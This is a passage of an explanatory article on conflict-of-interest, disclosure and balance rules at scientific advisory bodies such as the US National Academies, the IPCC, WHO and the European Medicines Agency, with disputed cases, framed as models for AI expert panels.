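# Conflict-of-interest and balance rules of scientific advisory bodies as models for AI panels

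## Scientific advisory bodies and why they have rules on interests

A scientific advisory body is a group of outside experts who give scientific advice or assessments to a government, a regulator or the public. Drug regulators consult such bodies before they approve a medicine, and governments use their reports as a shared factual basis for climate negotiations. Because the experts have jobs, grants, shareholdings and opinions of their own, many bodies have rules on who may sit, what members must declare, what happens when a member has a stake in the outcome, and how to balance points of view on a committee.

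Governments and researchers have begun to set up panels on artificial intelligence, a field in which many leading experts work for, or take money from, the companies whose products the panels assess. The rules of older scientific advisory bodies are the obvious models for these panels, but they mostly treat an expert with a stake as an exception, whom the body can usually replace. It is an open question which of these rules still work when most experts have ties to the industry.

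### The bodies

The US National Academies are a private non-profit institution that grew out of the National Academy of Sciences. For each study, they appoint a committee of volunteers, which writes a report, usually for the federal agency that pays for it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 1,331 such reports between January 1993 and June 1997 (*Federal Research*, 1998). About a quarter of committee members at that time came from industry.

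The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, recruits teams of volunteer scientists to assess the published research on climate change for the world's governments.

US federal advisory committees advise the President or a federal agency. The U.S. Code (2024) defines them to include almost any committee, panel or task force that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advise it on the evidence for particular drugs and devices, and those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review the science behind its regulations. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025) reports that the Trump administration had cut some 160 federal advisory committees, about 15 percent of the total. It made almost a third of these cuts against the recommendation of the agency in charge.

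In the European Union, expert groups at agencies such as the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority write scientific opinions on medicines and food risks for the European Commission and the member states.

### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition of a conflict of interest, which comes from medicine, is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, developed this definition in a 2009 chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It drew on *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Thompson (1993).

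The primary interest is whatever the person's role exists to serve. For a doctor that is the welfare of the patient, and for a member of an advisory body it is sound advice. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and loyalty to friends, students or colleagues. Most of these are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The committee defended regulating money first because money is easier to measure and compare, so a body can regulate it more fairly. Companies also exert their influence mainly through money. The committee's case did not depend on money corrupting more than ambition does. It also pointed to research in which even small gifts appeared to sway decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing.

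A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect. A judge who owns shares in a litigant steps aside even if no one has shown that the ruling would be wrong, and advisory bodies follow the same reasoning.

Experts often object that they would never let money influence them. The Institute of Medicine committee answered that nobody assessing a conflict can reliably discover motives, since expert work consists of many small judgments, and that a serious attempt would be slow and invade people's privacy. Some experts then ask to be judged on the quality of their work instead. But most people who depend on the work cannot judge it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Many decisions also have plausible reasons for several answers, and whether people accept them may depend on whether they trust whoever decided. Such trust is especially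 important for advisory bodies, because governments tend to send them questions that the evidence does not settle.

A finding of conflict is a judgment about a situation, not about a person's honesty. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), since replaced, calls its requirements "objective and prophylactic". It also says that allegations of conflict can undermine the conclusions of even a fully competent committee, so the rules protect public confidence as well as judgment.

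A body that excludes people because their interests pose a risk will exclude some who would have given good advice. It loses little when it can replace them with competent experts who have no stake, but where such experts are scarce, it may lose the knowledge it was looking for.

A tie is any financial, professional or personal link between an expert and an organisation with a stake in the advice. It becomes a conflict of interest only when the advisory body's own rules treat it as able to impair the expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage.

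### Conflict, bias and missing expertise

Critics who call a committee biased may have any of several faults in mind, and advisory bodies remedy them differently.

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias in its rules for the Academies' oversight boards. In one of its examples, a board is reviewing the plan for a study that will evaluate a federal programme, and one member works for the contractor that runs the programme. That member has a conflict of interest, because the study could affect the employer's income, and must stay out of the review. In another example, a board is considering a study of fuel-efficiency rules for cars, and a member has recently published an opinion piece arguing that better fuel efficiency is the wrong way to improve the environment. That is bias, meaning a view the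 member already holds. The member tells the rest of the board about the article and then takes full part.

Missing expertise is a fault of the whole committee, and it can occur even when every member is distinguished and has nothing to gain. If a public health study needs microbiologists, epidemiologists and statisticians but its committee has no statistician, the analysis may go wrong, and the remedy is to appoint one.

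Scientific advisory bodies try to keep conflicts out, balance biases against each other, and fill gaps in their members' knowledge. The Academies' 2003 policy limited this balancing by allowing them to turn away anyone so committed to one position that they were unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

The line between conflict and bias is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Under the same policy, an employee of an aerospace company could sit on a broad study of future space missions because the company had only a general business interest in the subject. The Academies classed that employment as a possible source of bias rather than a conflict. In *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, criticized how the Academies drew the line for a 13-member committee on the future use of monkeys and other primates in research.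 The Academies had flagged two members for possible conflicts because of their involvement with companies that produce alternatives to animal testing, but had flagged none of the members who make their living from primate research.

The institute wants less animal testing and sees the pattern as favouritism. A simpler explanation is that the rules count a stake in a company as a conflict of interest and a research career as a perspective. Still, the complaint has some support in the Institute of Medicine's own definition, which includes professional advancement among the secondary interests. A body that regulates only financial interests has chosen the ones it can measure, and it relies on a balance of perspectives among its members to deal with the rest.

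### How two sets of rules arose

The Academies' legal duties grew out of a lawsuit about closed meetings. Neither those duties nor the IPCC's policy began with a proven case of corrupted advice.

The Academies have for decades produced a guide to the care of laboratory animals, which federal health regulations require many research institutions to follow. A committee of 16, most of them scientists who used animals in research, prepared the seventh edition in the 1990s. It held public forums but deliberated in private. The Animal Legal Defense Fund and two other groups sued for access to the committee's meetings and records under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires advisory committees to open their meetings, keep minutes and have a balanced membership.

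The Act covered committees that agencies "established or utilized". The government and the Academy argued that an agency "utilized" a committee only if it managed or controlled it, which no agency had done here. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. Judge Silberman (1997), in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala*, relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision about a lawyers' committee that vetted candidates for judgeships. The justices had excluded that committee from the Act, but they had cited Academy committees as what Congress meant by "utilized". Because the Academy was a quasi-public body that Congress had created to advise the government, and the health department relied on the guide, the Act applied.

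The effect went far beyond laboratory animals. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997), the White House budget director warned that more than 450 Academy panels could now come under the Act. That would have almost doubled the number of committees that agencies run at their own discretion.

Academy officials told the GAO that they feared for the Academy's independence, because a federal official with the power to adjourn would have to attend every meeting. They also expected each committee to wait 6 to 12 months for its charter, and thought that open deliberations would inhibit debate and discourage people from serving. The GAO asked 12 current and former committee members about open deliberations. Three said they would probably refuse to serve, six said it would depend on the topic, and two said they would serve anyway.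 The sample is small, but 11 of the 12 wanted the Academy to keep the power to close its deliberations.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in the autumn of 1997, and by 17 December an amendment was law. Congress removed Academy committees from the Act's definition of an advisory committee and wrote separate duties for them, now in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. The Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints, let the public comment on them, and require them to report their relevant conflicts. It must also make its "best efforts" to ensure that the committee is "fairly balanced", that the report is the product of the Academy's own independent judgment, and that nobody with a relevant conflict serves unless the Academy discloses the conflict publicly and judges it unavoidable. An agency may not use a committee's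 advice if the Academy did not follow these rules in appointing it.

The plaintiffs had wanted access to the committees' meetings. Congress opened the sessions in which committees gather data from outsiders, but left the deliberations closed and regulated who could take part in them. The Academies already screened members for conflicts, so the amendment largely made this practice a condition for federal use of their reports.

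The IPCC had no comparable rules until 2011. In March 2010, after disputes over its impartiality and an error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August report, *Climate change assessments*, the Council found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest or disclosure policy for its leaders, its authors or the staff of its technical units. Only the central secretariat had such rules, which came from the UN agencies that employed its staff.

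Critics had questioned the chair's work as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards, and had complained that authors assessed their own research. The Council did not investigate either charge because it considered them outside its mandate. It argued instead that a body giving expert judgments on such important matters must attend to independence and bias if the public is to trust the results. It recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing the reports, and offered the US Academies' policy as a model.

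The policy that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Abu Dhabi that May closely follows the Academies' model. It distinguishes conflict of interest from bias in the same way and includes the same disclaimer of any judgment on character. It even uses the same example, in which a pending job application counts as a current interest but the possibility of applying later does not. The annexes on implementation and the disclosure form were still blank, and the IPCC returned to them in Kampala in November. Because the IPCC took up an existing approach, anyone looking to these bodies for guidance can treat their agreement as only weak evidence that the two institutions reached the same answer independently.

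### Five steps

Taken apart, the rules of all these bodies come down to five steps.

1. Define: the body states which ties count as a conflict of interest.
2. Declare: candidates and members list their ties on a form, the declaration of interests. The Academies' form in 1998 had five questions, on affiliations, finances, research support, government service and public statements.
3. Decide: someone compares the declaration with the definition and chooses what to do. The member may have to leave or may withdraw from part of the work (recusal), or the body may record a decision to let the member serve despite the conflict (a waiver).
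4. Balance: whoever appoints the committee looks at it as a whole and asks whether its expertise and points of view are broad enough for the task.
5. Enforce: someone has the power to act when members or the body itself break the rules. For the Academies, the 1997 amendment supplies a sanction from outside, because agencies may not use a report from a committee appointed in breach of it.

Many organisations do not define a conflict of interest. Of 54 manuals for writing medical guidelines that addressed disclosure, only 19 included a definition, according to *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*. One of the 19, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, refers to conditions in which a secondary interest does unduly influence judgment. Read literally, this requires proof of influence, which the Institute of Medicine's definition does not. *Disclosure,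 transparency, and accountability* found a definition in six of 45 policies for public medicines committees in South-East Asia. A committee without a definition can still collect declarations, but it has no agreed test to apply to them.

AI panels are either official assessment bodies, such as the UN and EU scientific panels, or elicitation panels. In an elicitation panel, experts follow a set procedure to give numerical judgments, such as the probability that AI will cause a particular harm.

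## What counts as a disqualifying conflict

To define a conflict of interest, an advisory body has to decide how large a financial interest must be, how recent a tie must be, whether a spouse's or employer's interests count, and how to treat research grants and published opinions. These details largely determine how many conflicts it finds. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in 2017 that the US National Academies had found a relevant conflict in only 14 of the about 5,500 experts they used in 2016. Critics who applied their own definitions to selected committees found conflicts far more often. In one count, 18 percent of the members of 21 committees had conflicts, including ten of the 11 members of one committee.

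### Five definitions

Under the National Academies' 2003 policy, a conflict was any financial or other interest that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or create an unfair competitive advantage for a person or organisation. An interest counted only if the committee's work could directly affect it, so staff had to consider what each study was for. A broad scientific study rarely raised conflicts because it did not affect any particular person's finances. If an agency was going to use the study in regulation, significant shareholders and employees of an affected company had a conflict, and a patent or work as an expert witness could also create one.

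The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, contains the current test for study committees. Members have a conflict if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their financial interests or those of an organisation with which they have a current tie, such as a job, paid consulting, a board seat or work as an expert witness. The Academies have dropped non-financial interests from the test, along with the question of whether an interest could impair someone's objectivity. Staff can apply the new test more consistently, but it doesn't cover people with ties to a company that the report would affect only indirectly or unpredictably.

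The IPCC (2024) has stayed closer to the Academies' older wording. It defines a conflict as any current "professional, financial or other interest" that could significantly impair objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. This definition adds the word "professional" and no longer requires the advantage to be competitive. IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, uses the same definition almost word for word. In the next paragraph of the IPCC policy, however, the IPCC describes a conflict as a situation in which someone could make a "direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. That is narrower, because a report can give an author's employer an unfair advantage without the author gaining anything.

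A stricter draft, which a task group put to the IPCC in 2011, counted an interest as a conflict if it merely appeared to impair objectivity. Under the policy in force, circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to question an author's objectivity are only a potential conflict. The author has to declare them but does not have to leave.

US federal law bases its test on financial interests, not objectivity. Outside experts on federal advisory committees usually serve as "special government employees", who are subject to section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, as other officials are. Under that section, it is a crime to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on one's own financial interests or those of certain other people and organisations, including one's employer. The statute does not cover people whom an agency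 appoints to represent an industry or another group. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin, 2006) reports that congressional auditors found in 2004 that numerous agencies had avoided the conflict rules entirely by calling their appointees representatives.

Under the policy it has applied since 2015, the European Medicines Agency divides experts' ties to the pharmaceutical industry into direct and indirect interests. Direct interests are employment by a company, consulting for one, a strategic advisory role, and financial interests such as shares. Indirect interests include work as an investigator on a company's clinical trial and company grants to the expert's institution. A current direct interest generally rules out membership of a scientific committee, while an indirect one leads to narrower restrictions. The agency sets the restrictions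 based on the type of tie, how recent it is, and the role the expert would play. It does not have to show that a particular decision would affect the expert's income.

| | Academies, 2003 | Academies, now | IPCC | US federal law | European Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | $10,000 minimum, on the forms | $15,000 minimum for each asset | No figure; "significant and relevant" interests | $15,000 in total for cases about specific parties; higher limits for general rules | No minimum for current holdings |
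| **Past ties** | Do not count once expired | Public disclosure for five years; no exclusion | Do not count once expired | Outside section 208; a separate impartiality rule covers the past year | Most count for three years |
| **Family** | Spouse and minor children | Spouse, partner and dependent children, for assets only | Anyone with a substantial shared interest | Spouse and minor children | Close family |
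| **Employer's interests** | Count if directly affected | Count if directly and predictably affected | Count if significant and relevant | Count, with an exemption for general matters | Employment by a company is a direct interest |
| **Research grants** | Conflict if the study could affect the funding, or the sponsor limits publication | Conflict unless merit-based and unrestricted | Authors declare them; case by case | Count mainly through the employer | Indirect interest |
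| **Future jobs** | A pending application counts | No separate question | A pending application counts | Negotiations and arrangements count | Plans to join a company count |
| **Published opinions** | Usually bias | Public disclosure for five years | Bias | Outside the statute | Outside the classes |

### Shares, families, grants and employers

The Academies' old limit of $10,000 comes from their disclosure forms, such as *Background Information and Confidential Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2016). Their 2003 policy mentions only "significant" holdings. The present limit of $15,000 is the same as the federal one, but the Academies apply it to each asset separately, so a member can own small stakes in many companies. Federal officials add up the publicly traded shares that a member, spouse and minor children hold in all the companies a case affects. Neither the Academies nor the IPCC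 sets a minimum for income, so a small consulting fee can count where a much larger shareholding does not.

The Academies' rules on families have become weaker in one respect. In 2016, when checking for conflicts, they asked members of regulatory committees whether the study could directly affect a spouse's job or the finances of the spouse's employer. Now a spouse's shares in a company can disqualify a member, but a spouse's job there only has to be disclosed. Most households depend far more on a salary than on $15,000 of shares, so the difference is hard to justify by the amount of money at stake. Adult children are outside the definition. In the Academies' example, a member of a fuel-efficiency committee must disclose that their daughter is a vice president for engineering at a car manufacturer. The IPCC asks its authors more broadly about anyone with whom they share substantial interests,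 including adult children, siblings, close colleagues and their own department.

Research grants are especially important for academic experts. Under the 2003 policy, company funding was a conflict in a regulatory study if the outcome could directly affect the funding. It was also a conflict if the research was on the same subject and the sponsor could limit what the researcher did or published. The present exemption covers support "awarded on the basis of merit without restrictions" on how the scientist does the research or publishes the results. This protects academic freedom, but a laboratory can depend on a company's money even when the company has no say over its papers. The European agency takes more account of this dependence because it counts a grant as an interest even if the scientist is free to publish.

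An employer's stake often doesn't count as a conflict when a committee's question is broad enough. The Academies used to class a "general business interest" as a source of possible bias rather than a conflict. Federal ethics regulations similarly let members of an advisory committee work on matters of general applicability, such as a rule for a whole industry, despite their employer's stake, as long as the matter would not affect that employer differently from others of its kind. This exemption does not cover a member's shares in the employer. Under tests like these, a committee that surveys a whole field could include many industry employees and report few conflicts or none, even though a broad report can matter more to an industry than a decision about one product.

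The Academies also ordinarily barred employees of the organisation paying for a study from sitting on the committee, although scientists at national laboratories often qualified for an exception. The IPCC has a comparable concern about governments, so its authors should avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped to write it.

### How the definition decides the count

Goozner and Maudlin wrote their report for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health-advocacy group. They examined 320 members of 21 Academy committees and counted a direct conflict if a member had a financial tie in the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in the committee's subject. At least 56 members, or 18 percent, met this definition. The total rises to 136, or 43 percent, when it includes ties to companies with no stake in the subject.

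The authors had no access to the members' disclosure forms and worked from public sources, so they may have missed some ties. They also chose mostly committees on health and environmental regulation, where such ties are likely to be common, so their rate does not apply to the Academies as a whole. The rate on some committees was far above the average. For example, ten of the 11 scientists reviewing the Energy Department's carbon storage programme had ties to carbon-emitting industries.

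The Academies' replies about individual members show why their own count was lower. The chair of a committee that wrote guidelines for human embryonic stem cell research served on a scientific board at the biotechnology company Genentech. Academy staff said this was not a conflict because the committee was dealing with bioethics, which would have "no differential on industry". A member of another committee, on the benefits and risks of eating seafood, had just co-written an industry-funded study of much the same question. The Academies' executive director answered that the authors had finished the study and submitted it for publication before the member joined.

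Both answers follow the 2003 policy, since one relies on its requirement of a direct effect and the other on its requirement of a current interest. Goozner and Maudlin acknowledged that their definition was stricter than the Academies', but still concluded that the appointments violated the spirit of the 1997 amendment that governs Academy committees. The amendment's conflict clause gives no look-back period, so their conclusion depends on accepting the one they chose. They had the stronger argument about the seafood study, though. The study appeared in a journal months after the committee began work, and its author had an obvious professional interest in its conclusions even if the funding had ended.

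It can also be hard to tell when a tie has ended. In 2003, environmental groups objected to a toxicologist on a panel about perchlorate, a rocket fuel component that had contaminated water supplies. The Academies said the toxicologist's work for industry was over. Then a new report commissioned by defence contractors appeared, listing the toxicologist as an author, and the Academies forced the toxicologist to resign.

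The next large dispute was about a 20-member National Academies committee whose 2016 report largely found genetically engineered crops safe. According to the report, the committee had identified no conflicts among its members. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies’ genetically engineered crop study*, found financial conflicts in six members. They looked back three years before the study began and set no minimum value for investments. Five of the six had received research funding from companies with an interest in such crops, and five had patents or patent applications in the field.

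Krimsky and Schwab found no shareholdings, so the difference in money thresholds did not cause this disagreement. The look-back period explains at most one case, a member whose industry funding dated from 2012. In Krimsky and Schwab's view, the other five members had patents or funding during their service and appeared to meet the Academies' own definition.

That is less certain than it sounds, partly because the 2003 policy made company funding a conflict only under particular conditions, while Krimsky and Schwab counted all such funding for work on engineered crops. Many of the patents they cite belong to universities or research foundations, with the committee member named as an inventor. Inventors often receive a share of the royalties, but Krimsky and Schwab did not establish whether these members did. Patents are an issue for the IPCC too. Thorstensen argued in *Patent-holders on expert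 committees* that patents increase the risk of bias, and found patent-holders most common among IPCC authors writing about infrastructure, industry and transport.

The National Academies (2017) replied that all the members had complied with the Academies' policy, and called it "unfair and disingenuous" of the critics to substitute their own idea of a conflict. They did not discuss the six cases individually. Because the Academies keep their reviews of members' interests confidential, outsiders could not tell whether the Academies had judged the patents and grants harmless or had not known about them.

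Krimsky and Schwab also found that the six members supplied all the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. They presented this as a reason for concern, since these members may have written whole chapters. But if the Academies had used Krimsky and Schwab's definition to exclude people, the committee would have had to find replacements in all five fields or do without that expertise.

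A second committee, appointed in 2016 at the White House's request, posed the problem of future profits. Its 13 members had to predict which biotechnologies might arise over the next 15 years and advise on how to regulate them. The Academies disclosed conflicts for two members, one who worked for Dow AgroSciences and one who had investments in a company that could benefit from the study. The Academies kept both because they could not find anyone else with the same expertise. The Bioscience Resource Project, which is critical of the committee, counted six members with conflicts. Strom (2016), in the New York Times article *National biotechnology panel faces new conflict of interest questions*, counted nine who could be said to have potential conflicts.

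One of the disputed members was a Yale professor who had founded enEvolv, a start-up that engineers microbes to make chemicals. The professor also had research funding from DuPont and two patents with possible uses in synthetic biology. Strom reported that an Academies spokesman said none of this had to be disclosed as a conflict, because the company's technologies were not yet in use. The spokesman said a conflict of interest "applies only to current interests, not prospective ones".

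This stretched the rule, which excluded future interests because they are speculative and gave the example of a job for which someone might one day apply. A founder's stake already exists, even if the company has nothing to sell, and its present value depends on what investors expect. Those expectations depend partly on future regulation, which was the committee's subject. A panel on a new technology that follows the Academies' reading will admit start-up founders and exclude employees of established firms, although the founders may have more to gain.

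### What the Academies changed

In April 2017, two months after the crops study appeared, the Academies announced a review of their policy. They immediately began to name members with conflicts in the reports themselves and in the drafts sent to peer reviewers, where previously they had named them only on their website. *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023), for example, has an appendix for this purpose. They also immediately extended the disclosure rules to their own staff. The staff officer who recommended the 13 biotechnology experts was applying at the time to lead a non-profit organisation whose board included three of them. The officer had not told the Academies about the application, which would have counted as a current interest for a committee member.

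Neither change affected the definition of a conflict. Taylor writes in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies were still considering the money threshold and whether to include past ties. The National Academies committee that wrote the crops report denied that complaints about its members had caused the review.

Krimsky and Schwab had asked the Academies to abolish the $10,000 threshold and cover the previous three years. In September 2021, the Academies adopted a new policy that instead raised the threshold to $15,000 and looked back five years, but only for disclosure. If someone left a company the month before joining a committee, that past relationship is disclosed to the public but does not count as a conflict.

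The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected in a letter that December. POGO (2021) pointed out that a member of a committee on medicines could own $14,999.99 of shares in each of an unlimited number of drug companies. It wanted any current holding, or any relevant relationship from the previous ten years, to disqualify a member. It also wanted to end the exemption for merit-based research grants and to require members to name the companies behind payments from consulting firms. Under its proposal, the Academies could still make exceptions if they explained each one publicly.

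The group's main example was a 14-member committee on the cost of injectable drugs that come in oversized vials, which reported in February 2021. The Academies had disclosed conflicts for two members, and POGO found that seven more had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One was an expert witness for Merck, at $875 an hour, while on the committee. The group also cited a 2011 report on pain relief. Nine of that report's 19 panel members had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of the work.

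These cases predate the policy in the letter, and the current definition would treat some of them differently. Work as an expert witness now counts as a conflict if the committee's report could directly and predictably affect the client. The objection to the share limit is stronger, but the Academies could answer much of it by adding up a member's holdings, as federal officials do in cases about specific parties. The ten-year rule is harder to defend in fields where most senior people have worked with industry. The Academies would have to make exceptions for much of a committee in those fields, so in practice the rule would require explanations more often than it excluded people.

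### Advocacy groups and companies

In May 2011 the IPCC released a special report on renewable energy and publicised it with the claim that renewables could meet close to 80 percent of the world's energy needs by 2050. The IPCC had examined four of 164 scenarios in detail, and the figure came from the most optimistic of the four. Greenpeace had developed that scenario with a renewable-energy trade association. Sven Teske, a Greenpeace employee and a lead author of the scenario, was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it.

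Stephen McIntyre, a blogger and critic of climate research, drew attention to the connection in June. The environmental writer Mark Lynas, who accepts mainstream climate science, argued that campaigners should not be lead authors because they would then be reviewing their own work. The IPCC's defenders answered that the scenario had been published in a peer-reviewed journal and was only one of many in the report. The same month, in a letter quoted by Curry (2011), the US congressman Paul Broun accused the IPCC of delay and urged it to adopt a rigorous conflict policy before its next session. The IPCC had adopted its policy in May but did not yet have the procedures ready for applying it.

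The policy probably would not have excluded Teske. The IPCC asks on its form about pay from "a commercial entity or other organization" with an interest in the subject, so authors have to declare a job at Greenpeace just as they would one at an oil company. But a campaigner who believes in renewable energy does not obviously make a direct and material gain when a report favours it. The better argument for a conflict is that prominent treatment in an IPCC report gave Greenpeace an unfair advantage. The Academies' 2003 policy treated assessing one's own work as a conflict only when that was the central purpose of the study, which it was not here.

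The IPCC has not automatically barred company employees from writing its reports either. Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist at ExxonMobil, was a lead author of its 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C. In principle, the IPCC expects author teams to include people with different affiliations who balance one another.

The Academies distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of employer. A current job with a company disqualifies a member if the report could directly and predictably affect the company's finances. Members who work for an organisation that has only taken a public position on the issue just have to disclose it. For example, the Academies' rules for oversight boards let an officer of a non-profit that campaigns for uncrewed space missions take full part in reviewing a study of NASA's astrophysics research, as long as the officer tells the other board members about the role. Under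 the stricter 2003 policy, being the current president of a professional society with a fixed position on the issue could count as a conflict. In federal law, a conflict also depends on the employer's financial interest, which an advocacy group is less likely to have, and the European agency's classes cover only industry.

Goozner and Maudlin drew a similar distinction. They assumed that General Motors' chief scientist and a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, would both reflect their employers' views, and they wanted committees to balance such people. But they counted only ties to companies and industry groups as direct conflicts.

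The distinction makes sense for employers, because a company may gain or lose large sums through a regulation, while an advocacy group usually has no comparable financial stake. The difference is smaller for their employees. A Greenpeace scientist who signed a report against renewable energy might face much the same trouble at work as an oil company scientist who signed one in favour of it. If the concern is pressure on the member's judgment, a salary from either employer could create it, but a test based on the employer's finances will identify only the oil company scientist's conflict.

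## Declaring interests and checking the declarations

An advisory body can apply its definition of a conflict only to the ties it knows about, and it learns of most of them from the experts. The IPCC tells authors in the guidance attached to its *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) that it relies on their "professionalism, common sense, and honesty". Other bodies rely on experts in much the same way, but differ in how they check the declarations and how much of them they publish.

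### From the form to the public

The IPCC keeps its forms confidential. It asks authors about jobs, consulting, research support, investments, patents, testimony, unpaid positions and who pays for their IPCC travel. Each author's form goes to the staff office of the working group writing the report. The elected scientists who lead the group evaluate it before the author may start work. A Conflict of Interest Committee, made up of senior IPCC office-holders and two legal experts from UN bodies, reviews the leaders' own forms. Everyone must report changes promptly and update the form each year.

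The IPCC archives the forms for five years after the assessment cycle ends and then destroys them. The public learns about an author's interests only in the exceptional case where the IPCC keeps the author despite a conflict. The procedures don't require anyone to compare a form with outside records. The IPCC (2026) reported in March that the committee had reviewed the annual updates of all 46 members of its two leadership bodies and found no conflict. The working groups had not identified any in their reports for 2025 either. These findings may well be right, but outsiders can't check them because the committee's report doesn't describe any of the declared interests.

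The World Health Organization (WHO) also keeps the form itself confidential but publishes a summary. On the September 2014 version, WHO asks about the previous four years and how much money was involved. If an expert leaves out an amount, WHO assumes the interest is significant. Experts must also declare any tie to the tobacco industry, even if it is unrelated to the meeting.

The official in charge of the meeting reads the form alongside the expert's CV. In its guidelines, WHO also tells staff to search the internet and look at the expert's declarations for earlier meetings. Staff are to publish the candidates' names and short biographies and allow at least two weeks for comments. If a comment reveals a relevant interest the expert did not declare, the expert amends the form and WHO assesses it again.

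At the start of the meeting, the chair reads out a summary of the relevant interests, which WHO later includes in the report. The summary gives ranges or general descriptions instead of exact sums, such as "significant shareholding" for a holding worth more than $5,000 in a single company. WHO's staff manual is less firm about publication. Under the manual, WHO "may" disclose declared interests in publications if the Director-General thinks this is in the organisation's interest.

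Under the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, the agency's experts submit a declaration of interests and a CV, and update the declaration every year and whenever their interests change. The agency's system automatically labels each expert as having direct, indirect or no interests, and staff then decide what the expert may do in each procedure. Anyone can look up an expert's declaration, label and CV on the agency's website, and the minutes of its scientific committees show who had to stay out of which discussion.

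The National Academies have moved from the IPCC's approach towards EMA's. Under their 2003 policy, members declared their interests in confidence and discussed them with the rest of the committee at its first meeting and once a year after that. The head of the agency paying for the study could ask to see the information, but the public could not. The National Academies still keep members' disclosure forms confidential and retain them only until the project ends. However, they publish the relationships and public positions that members must now disclose, including positions taken in speeches and social media posts. They do this when they announce the committee and again in its report. On the form, they ask members for the dates of past relationships but not for amounts.

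| | National Academies | IPCC | WHO | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Updates** | Promptly | Promptly and yearly | Promptly; new form for each meeting | At any change and yearly |
| **First reader** | Project staff | Working group's staff office | Official in charge of the meeting | Automatic label, then staff |
| **Means of checking** | Public comments | No set check | CV, internet, earlier forms, public comments | CV; later checks on a random sample |
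| **What the public sees** | Relevant relationships and statements | Nothing, with rare exceptions | Summary in the report | Full declaration, label and CV |

### How often declarations are wrong

EMA is unusual in publishing the results of its checks. It had 5,276 experts at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 – European Medicines Agency Annual Report on Independence* (2026). That year it compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46, or 4.9 percent. Fifteen experts had left out a recent job, consultancy or role in a clinical trial that was listed on their CV. Another 14 had not declared their affiliation to a research organisation, a new requirement that year. Most of the rest had declared something unnecessarily or put it in the wrong place.

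The agency also checked a random sample of 225 serving experts. It recorded 23 problems, including 17 where the expert's declaration did not match the CV or another version of the declaration. EMA concluded that none of the problems had allowed someone with a competing interest to take part in a discussion.

These error rates are low, but they come from comparing each expert's declaration with the expert's own CV, which won't reveal an interest left off both. EMA also investigated two experts in 2025 who had failed to declare interests that were incompatible with their work. One had financial interests in industry, and the other was a current consultant for a drug company. EMA decided that neither omission was intentional or grossly negligent. The first expert gave up the financial interests, and the second kept the consultancy and left.

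### Comments on provisional members

The National Academies' appointments to a committee are provisional when first announced. The Academies post the members' names online, invite formal comments for 20 calendar days, and consider the comments before making the appointments final. The law lets them take comments after the appointments instead if asking beforehand isn't practicable.

Outside information can change who sits on a committee. In 2016 the FDA asked the Academies for a report on prescription opioids. On the Friday before the first meeting, Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the Academies about two provisional members. Gregory Terman was a director of the American Pain Society, which had received at least $132,500 from drug companies. Mary Lynn McPherson, a professor of pharmacy, had received at least $300,000 in grants and residencies that opioid makers funded. By the time the committee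 met the following Wednesday, the Academies had dropped both of them and two other pain specialists (Perrone, 2016, *Painkiller panel drops experts linked to pharma industry*).

The Academies gave no public explanation. Terman expressed pride in the society's work, and McPherson's university said the companies had not influenced the research. The case shows that objections can get members removed even at the last minute, but these objections came from a senator whose investigators had looked into the members' backgrounds. Even the investigators had not had time to examine the whole committee. A member of the public with only a short biography to go on would have found it much harder to raise a specific objection.

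### The pain committee

The best-known dispute over undisclosed ties at the Academies is about an earlier report on pain. In 2011 a 19-member committee of the Institute of Medicine estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain, more than the number with heart disease, cancer and diabetes combined. Drug companies cited the figure when seeking approval for new opioids, and the head of the FDA cited it in response to criticism of the agency's approval of a powerful painkiller.

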